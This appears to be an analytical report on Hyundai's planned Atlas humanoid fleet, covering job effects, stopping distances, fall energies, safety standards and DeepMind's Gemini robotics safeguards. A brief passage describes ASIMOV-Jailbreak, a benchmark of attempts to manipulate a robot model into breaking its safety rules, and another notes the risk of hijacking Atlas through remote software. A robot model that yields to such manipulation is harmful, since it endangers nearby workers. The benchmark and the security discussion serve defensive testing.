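Most of that work may be outside South Korea, because the fleet is for plants worldwide. Hyundai has not published a breakdown by country, but if a third of the robots went to Korean plants, they could do the work of about 11,700 people, or 18% of the two unions' members. The share would be higher among production workers, since some members have other jobs.

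These figures also assume that Atlas learns assembly. By the earlier estimate, sequencing would use only about 2,900 robots across the group, so at most a few thousand jobs would be exposed at first. In October, *공장 안에선 아틀라스, 도로 위에서는 자율주행 AI* (설, 2026) described a plan to begin with simple repetitive work and the riskier assembly of heavy parts. Some workers would be glad to give up the heaviest jobs, but Hyundai has not said how many of the 25,000 robots would do them.

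Robots will also create some jobs, because people have to train, supervise and repair them. If supervising each robot takes 10% of a worker's time, a fleet of 25,000 on two shifts would need 5,000 people, or one for every seven people whose work the robots do. Trainers and repair crews would add to the total, although many of the training center's jobs will be in Georgia, where it is located. Hyundai's promise of new work is believable, but on these assumptions the new jobs would replace only a small part of the old work, unless cheaper production lets Hyundai sell many more cars.

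Hyundai could reduce its workforce without dismissing anyone by not replacing retirees. Woo and Kim reported in *Survival Crisis Halts 'Solo Labor Row'* that the union had accepted natural attrition and reassignment during an earlier change in production methods. If careers last 30 years and members' ages are evenly spread, about 1,300 of the Hyundai union's members retire each year. Even with the 500 promised hires, the union would shrink by about 2,100 members over 2027 and 2028, before Atlas had done any work in South Korea.

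At that rate, it would take about nine years of retirements with no hiring to offset 11,700 jobs at Hyundai alone, or five to six years if Kia's workers were included and retired at the same pace. A higher retirement age would lengthen this period, because fewer people would leave while the robots were being introduced. Meeting the union's demand for retirement at 65 would therefore make a guarantee against dismissals, which the union failed to win, more valuable.

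## Safety around people

Atlas weighs 90 kilograms and can fall over, so workers who share a floor with it will need protection. When an emergency stop cuts power to an ordinary industrial arm, brakes lock the joints and bolts hold the base to the floor. Atlas needs power to balance, so cutting the power could make it fall on somebody nearby. MIT Technology Review reported that a study group at the engineering association IEEE considers tipping over the main safety problem with humanoids.

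### Stopping without a fall

Safety engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop halts the machine but leaves the power on. A humanoid can stand still after a category 2 stop, but people's safety then depends on the same motors and software that may have caused the emergency. A category 1 stop avoids this dependence if the robot has time to sit or kneel before losing power.

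According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company once gave its humanoid Digit an external safety controller, but the robot would fall if it lost contact with the controller. Agility then put a separate industrial computer inside Digit, which can step in if the main control system makes a bad decision, and added a category 1 stop. Its newest model, Digit 5, can stop or sit down when people come close. Agility designed it to work without the barriers that earlier Digits needed, according to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026). The article, by Bloomberg, still describes legged humanoids as less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled robots.

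### How far, how hard

Boston Dynamics has not published a walking speed for Atlas, so assume 1 meter a second. China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, require a robot to be able to walk at least that fast without a load, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). Assume also that Atlas takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 m/s². Its stopping distance is

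d = v · t + v² / (2a) = 1 × 0.2 + 1² / (2 × 1) = 0.7 meters

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate. The stop takes 1.2 seconds, and a person who keeps walking toward the robot at 1.6 meters a second covers another 1.9 meters in that time. Atlas therefore has to start reacting when the person is at least 2.6 meters away, or 3.2 meters if it is holding a part 60 centimeters in front of it. It may need more room if it has to finish a step before it can stand still.

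This is close to the advice of Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, "to not come closer than three meters to a full size walking robot" (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). The Chinese standards recommend at most 0.5 meters a second near people, and slowing to that speed reduces the 2.6 meters in the example to 1.3.

If Atlas does hit someone, the harm depends partly on its energy. Walking at 1 meter a second, it has

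½ · m · v² = ½ × 90 × 1² = 45 joules

In a fall, its center of mass might drop by 0.8 meters, which releases

m · g · h = 90 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 710 joules

or about 16 times as much.

The average force of a collision is its energy divided by the robot's stopping distance. If Atlas walked into someone who had a rack behind them, and padding and flesh gave way by 2 centimeters, the force would average 45 joules / 0.02 meters = 2,250 newtons. Guidance from ISO, the international standards organization, for robots that share a space with people suggests limits of about 140 newtons for steady pressure on the chest and 280 for a brief impact. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms, moving at the same speed, would average only 125 newtons, with a peak of perhaps twice that. So a light touch from Atlas's arm could be acceptable, but the whole robot walking into a person would not be.

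Thicker padding would reduce these forces, but not enough to make a fall onto a person safe. A cushion would have to compress by 2.5 meters to absorb 710 joules at 280 newtons. Atlas has to avoid falling near people, or people have to stay out of the area where it could fall.

### Atlas without a fence

Atlas has an onboard system that detects people and vehicles. Boston Dynamics borrowed some of its methods from the autonomous vehicle industry. If a person walks within a certain radius, Atlas pauses until they pass. The company calls this "fenceless guarding" because sensors replace a physical fence. Atlas also has padding and few places that could trap a finger, which are meant to reduce injuries if someone touches the robot.

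The January announcement gives neither the radius nor the time Atlas takes to stop. It also does not specify whether the robot stands, kneels or sits when someone presses an emergency stop, or what it does if the detection system fails. A factory's safety engineers would need all of this information before they removed a fence.

Vision Systems Design's *Inside Atlas* (2026) reports that the handles on Atlas's back block part of its all-round camera view, and software has to manage the hidden areas. Boston Dynamics kept the handles because people who move an unpowered Atlas need something safe to hold. The area behind the robot matters more for safety than on most machines, because Atlas can turn its torso halfway round and reach there without taking a step.

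Pausing also reduces Atlas's working time. If the robot pauses whenever someone is within 3 meters, a person who walks straight past its position at 1.6 meters a second stops it for almost four seconds. At 60 people an hour, Atlas loses about 6% of its time. A plant can move its walkways, or the robot can slow down before it has to stop. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* describes the second option and argues for responses in proportion to the risk. The author works for a supplier, but the physics supports the argument, because a slower robot needs less clearance.

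A robot that pauses whenever someone comes near can share a building with people, but it can't hand them a part. Hyundai's talk of robots that collaborate with people therefore goes further than the protections Boston Dynamics has described. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, the roboticist Melonee Wise said that ordinary mobile robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, while humanoids are more complex because they also have to balance and handle things.

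### Standards for a robot that has to balance

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. ISO revised it in 2025, adding earlier guidance on contact between robots and people. The American counterpart is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. Hyundai can use these standards now, but they were written mainly for robot arms that stay in one place.

Other standards leave the same gap. *ISO/NP 25785-1*, published by the Manufacturing Technologies Association, a British trade group, makes the case for a new standard. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance, and the service robot standard does not address industrial sites.

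| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots, mainly fixed arms, and their installation | Revised in 2025 and in use |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots in the United States | In use; Part 3, on the duties of users, dates from 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced | Committee draft |
| ISO 25785-2 | Fitting such robots into a particular workplace | Planned |

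ISO 25785-1 is the standard that would fit Atlas best. By June 2026, ISO had begun consulting its committee on a draft, but a wider vote and final approval are still to come. Work started in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a robot component maker that takes part in the working group. That timeline would end in mid-2028, the year Hyundai wants Atlas to start regular work, so a small delay at ISO would mean that Atlas starts before the standard is finished.

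The finished standard will still not cover some of Atlas's uses. The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls, and trainers at RMAC walk Atlas through tasks in a similar way. The exclusion may not apply to a robot that can also walk by itself. The draft also excludes hazards from freezers and other extreme climates, although Boston Dynamics rates Atlas for temperatures down to -20°C. Part 2, which matters most for a workstation full of racks, carts and people, does not have a draft yet.

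Hyundai does not have to wait for either document. US law has no special rule for humanoids, but employers have a general duty to protect workers from serious hazards that they know about. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* suggests that, for now, balancing robots should at least meet the standards for fixed and mobile ones. Hyundai could apply ISO 10218 to Atlas's arms and R15.08 to its movement through the plant, and assess the risk of falls separately. The new part of R15.08 helps because, as ANSI explains, it describes what users must do to operate mobile robots safely in their own buildings. An independent tester such as TÜV Rheinland can validate the functions that stop the robot.

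The simplest precaution is to keep people away at first. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said nobody could put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needed its own plexiglass enclosure of 10 by 20 (presumably feet). Parts sequencing avoids much of this problem because Hyundai can do it in a separate area, with one fence around all the robots and with carts moving across the boundary. Assembly on the line would be much harder to fence off. With a fence, Hyundai would lose some of the flexibility Boston Dynamics advertises, but it could collect thousands of hours of evidence on falls before anyone works beside Atlas.

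### Safeguards in the Gemini models

DeepMind's models add a different kind of protection, based on understanding the scene. A proximity sensor can detect that a person is two meters away, but not that the person is kneeling under the shelf where Atlas is about to put a wheel. Pappas, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a similar example in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*: a robot can pour hot water into a mug but must not pour it onto someone's hand, even though the movement is nearly the same.

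The reasoning model, ER 2, detects people through the robot's cameras. If someone comes too close, it calls a stop function as it would any other tool, and the robot's own software then stops the robot. Hansen and Xu found that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it continue only once the area was clear. The decision to continue deserves as much testing as the decision to stop, because someone the cameras no longer detect may be crouching behind a cart.

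ER 2 is too slow to be the main protection against a collision. Google's streaming service accepts one picture a second, and Hansen and Xu describe the model's response time only as less than a second. In the worst case, almost two seconds could pass before Atlas began to brake. At the walking speeds in the earlier example, the robot and the person would come

2 × (1 + 1.6) = 5.2 meters

closer in that time, and another 2.1 meters closer while Atlas braked. The model would have to notice a person more than 7 meters away, compared with 2.6 meters for a system that reacts in 0.2 seconds. It can help by slowing Atlas down early, when it sees somebody heading toward the robot's path, but the emergency stop has to come from faster equipment on the robot.

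The ER 2 model is also supposed to block a VLA's request to use a tool unsafely. It should recognize impossible jobs, such as an order for Atlas to lift 60 kilograms when its limit is 50, and ask a person when it is unsure.

With version 2.5, DeepMind extended the safeguards to the VLA, which steers the robot's movements away from hazards. This fills a gap, since a sensible plan can still lead to a dangerous movement. For example, a robot told to put a handle on a rack could move its hand through the space where a worker is leaning in. Steering around the worker also saves time compared with stopping and waiting.

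### What DeepMind tests

DeepMind names its safety benchmarks ASIMOV, after the science fiction writer who invented the three laws of robotics. ASIMOV-2.0, released with version 1.5 of the models, draws on records of real injuries. According to the paper *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, it tests whether a model understands the risks in a written scenario and how severe they are. It also uses artificially generated videos, and tasks with physical limits in which the model must point to an object or place that satisfies a safety rule. The reasoning model got the best results on the pointing tasks after extra training to think about safety.

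The July 2026 benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests a model that directs a robot. It covers four abilities: enforcing safety rules, monitoring the surroundings, judging whether a task is physically possible, and asking people for clarification. Parada cites refusing unsafe tool calls as an example. The benchmark is closer to factory work than a written quiz is, because a model may correctly identify a lift as dangerous on a quiz and still approve it in the middle of a long job.

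DeepMind tested ER 2 on two further benchmarks, one for following safety instructions and one for detecting people nearby. Hansen and Xu compared it with ER 1.6 and leading general models, and ER 2 did better than all of them on both. The comparison is good evidence of progress between versions, but it doesn't measure how often ER 2 would fail on Atlas, which has its own cameras, blind spots and stopping distance.

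ASIMOV-Jailbreak measures how well a robot model keeps to its safety rules when someone tries to manipulate it into breaking them. In a car plant, that person is more likely to be an impatient employee than a saboteur. A high score means the model resisted the attempts in the test, but people can invent new ones, so DeepMind has also been developing software that automatically and continuously searches for weaknesses.

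For version 2.5, DeepMind also measured safe task completion near obstacles and people. Combining safety and completion in one measure is sensible, because a robot can avoid hitting anyone by never moving, and one that finishes every job may pass too close to people. But plant operators would want separate counts of unfinished tasks and safety failures, since a blow to the head may kill someone, which is far more serious than losing a few minutes to an unfinished rack.

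### A good score and a certified stop

In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, who runs the Italian humanoid maker, distinguished a machine that is "clever on average" from one that is "safe in the worst case". Pucci's company expects to launch a humanoid with independent safety controls between 2028 and 2030, so the remark also promotes its approach, but the numbers support the distinction.

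ISO 13849 grades safety functions by how often they fail dangerously. Performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If 60 people an hour approach a robot whose model detects 99% of them, an excellent score on most benchmarks, the model misses one person every 100 minutes on average, or 600,000 in a million hours. This comparison somewhat overstates the danger, because the model processes several images of each person and a missed detection does not always lead to a collision. But the extra images help little if glare or an unusual posture causes the model to miss the person in all of them.

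More testing alone cannot close this gap. To show with reasonable confidence that a function fails less than once in a million hours, engineers would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure. A hundred robots running day and night would need more than three years to accumulate those hours, and any software update could require starting the count again.

Manufacturers build safety functions from simple parts with known failure rates. Two separate channels check each other, and the machine stops if they disagree. Engineers can then calculate how often both will fail together. They have no accepted way to do this for a large neural network, whose errors depend on what is in front of the camera. Control Design's *When will humanoid robots be safe enough for the manufacturing floor?* (2025) describes one solution, which is to run the safety function on its own controller, separate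 from the robot's main software.

Certification does not make accidents impossible either. The 25,000 robots Hyundai plans would together work about 100 million hours a year. If each robot's stop function failed just under once per million hours, there would be nearly 100 dangerous failures a year, though few would happen just as someone stepped in front of a robot. A robot may also fall even though its certified stop works perfectly, unless the engineers included falling in the hazards they assessed.

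DeepMind does not present its models as a replacement for certified equipment. Parada describes a "multi-layered approach" in which AI safeguards add to traditional physical ones. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice may cover. It also says the feature that stops work when people enter the robot's area is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and the terms for ER 2 prohibit safety-critical use.

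Adding a model's warnings to conventional safety equipment works well as long as the two fail for different reasons. For example, if the equipment misses ten hazards a year and the model catches nine of them, one remains. But if both rely on the same cameras, a dirty lens can make both fail at once. The benefit also disappears if a plant treats a high benchmark score as a reason to shrink the pause radius or take down a fence. On present evidence, Hyundai has good reason to use the model's warnings, but not to replace a certified stop with them.

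### Remote control and software security

Operators can assign Atlas work remotely through the Orbit software. Anyone who broke into Orbit or the robot's remote controls could misuse a machine that lifts 50 kilograms. Boston Dynamics says Orbit has passed a SOC 2 Type II audit, which examines a company's security controls over a period of months. Such an audit covers how the company protects its systems and data, not whether a false command could make Atlas hurt someone. Customers can run Orbit on their own servers and, according to Boston Dynamics, restrict what each user may do.

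There is little research on the risk of humanoids being hacked. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies on humanoid safety and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity. Hyundai could limit the damage from a hack by ensuring that no remote command, software update or Gemini model can switch off the controller that stops the robot to protect people.
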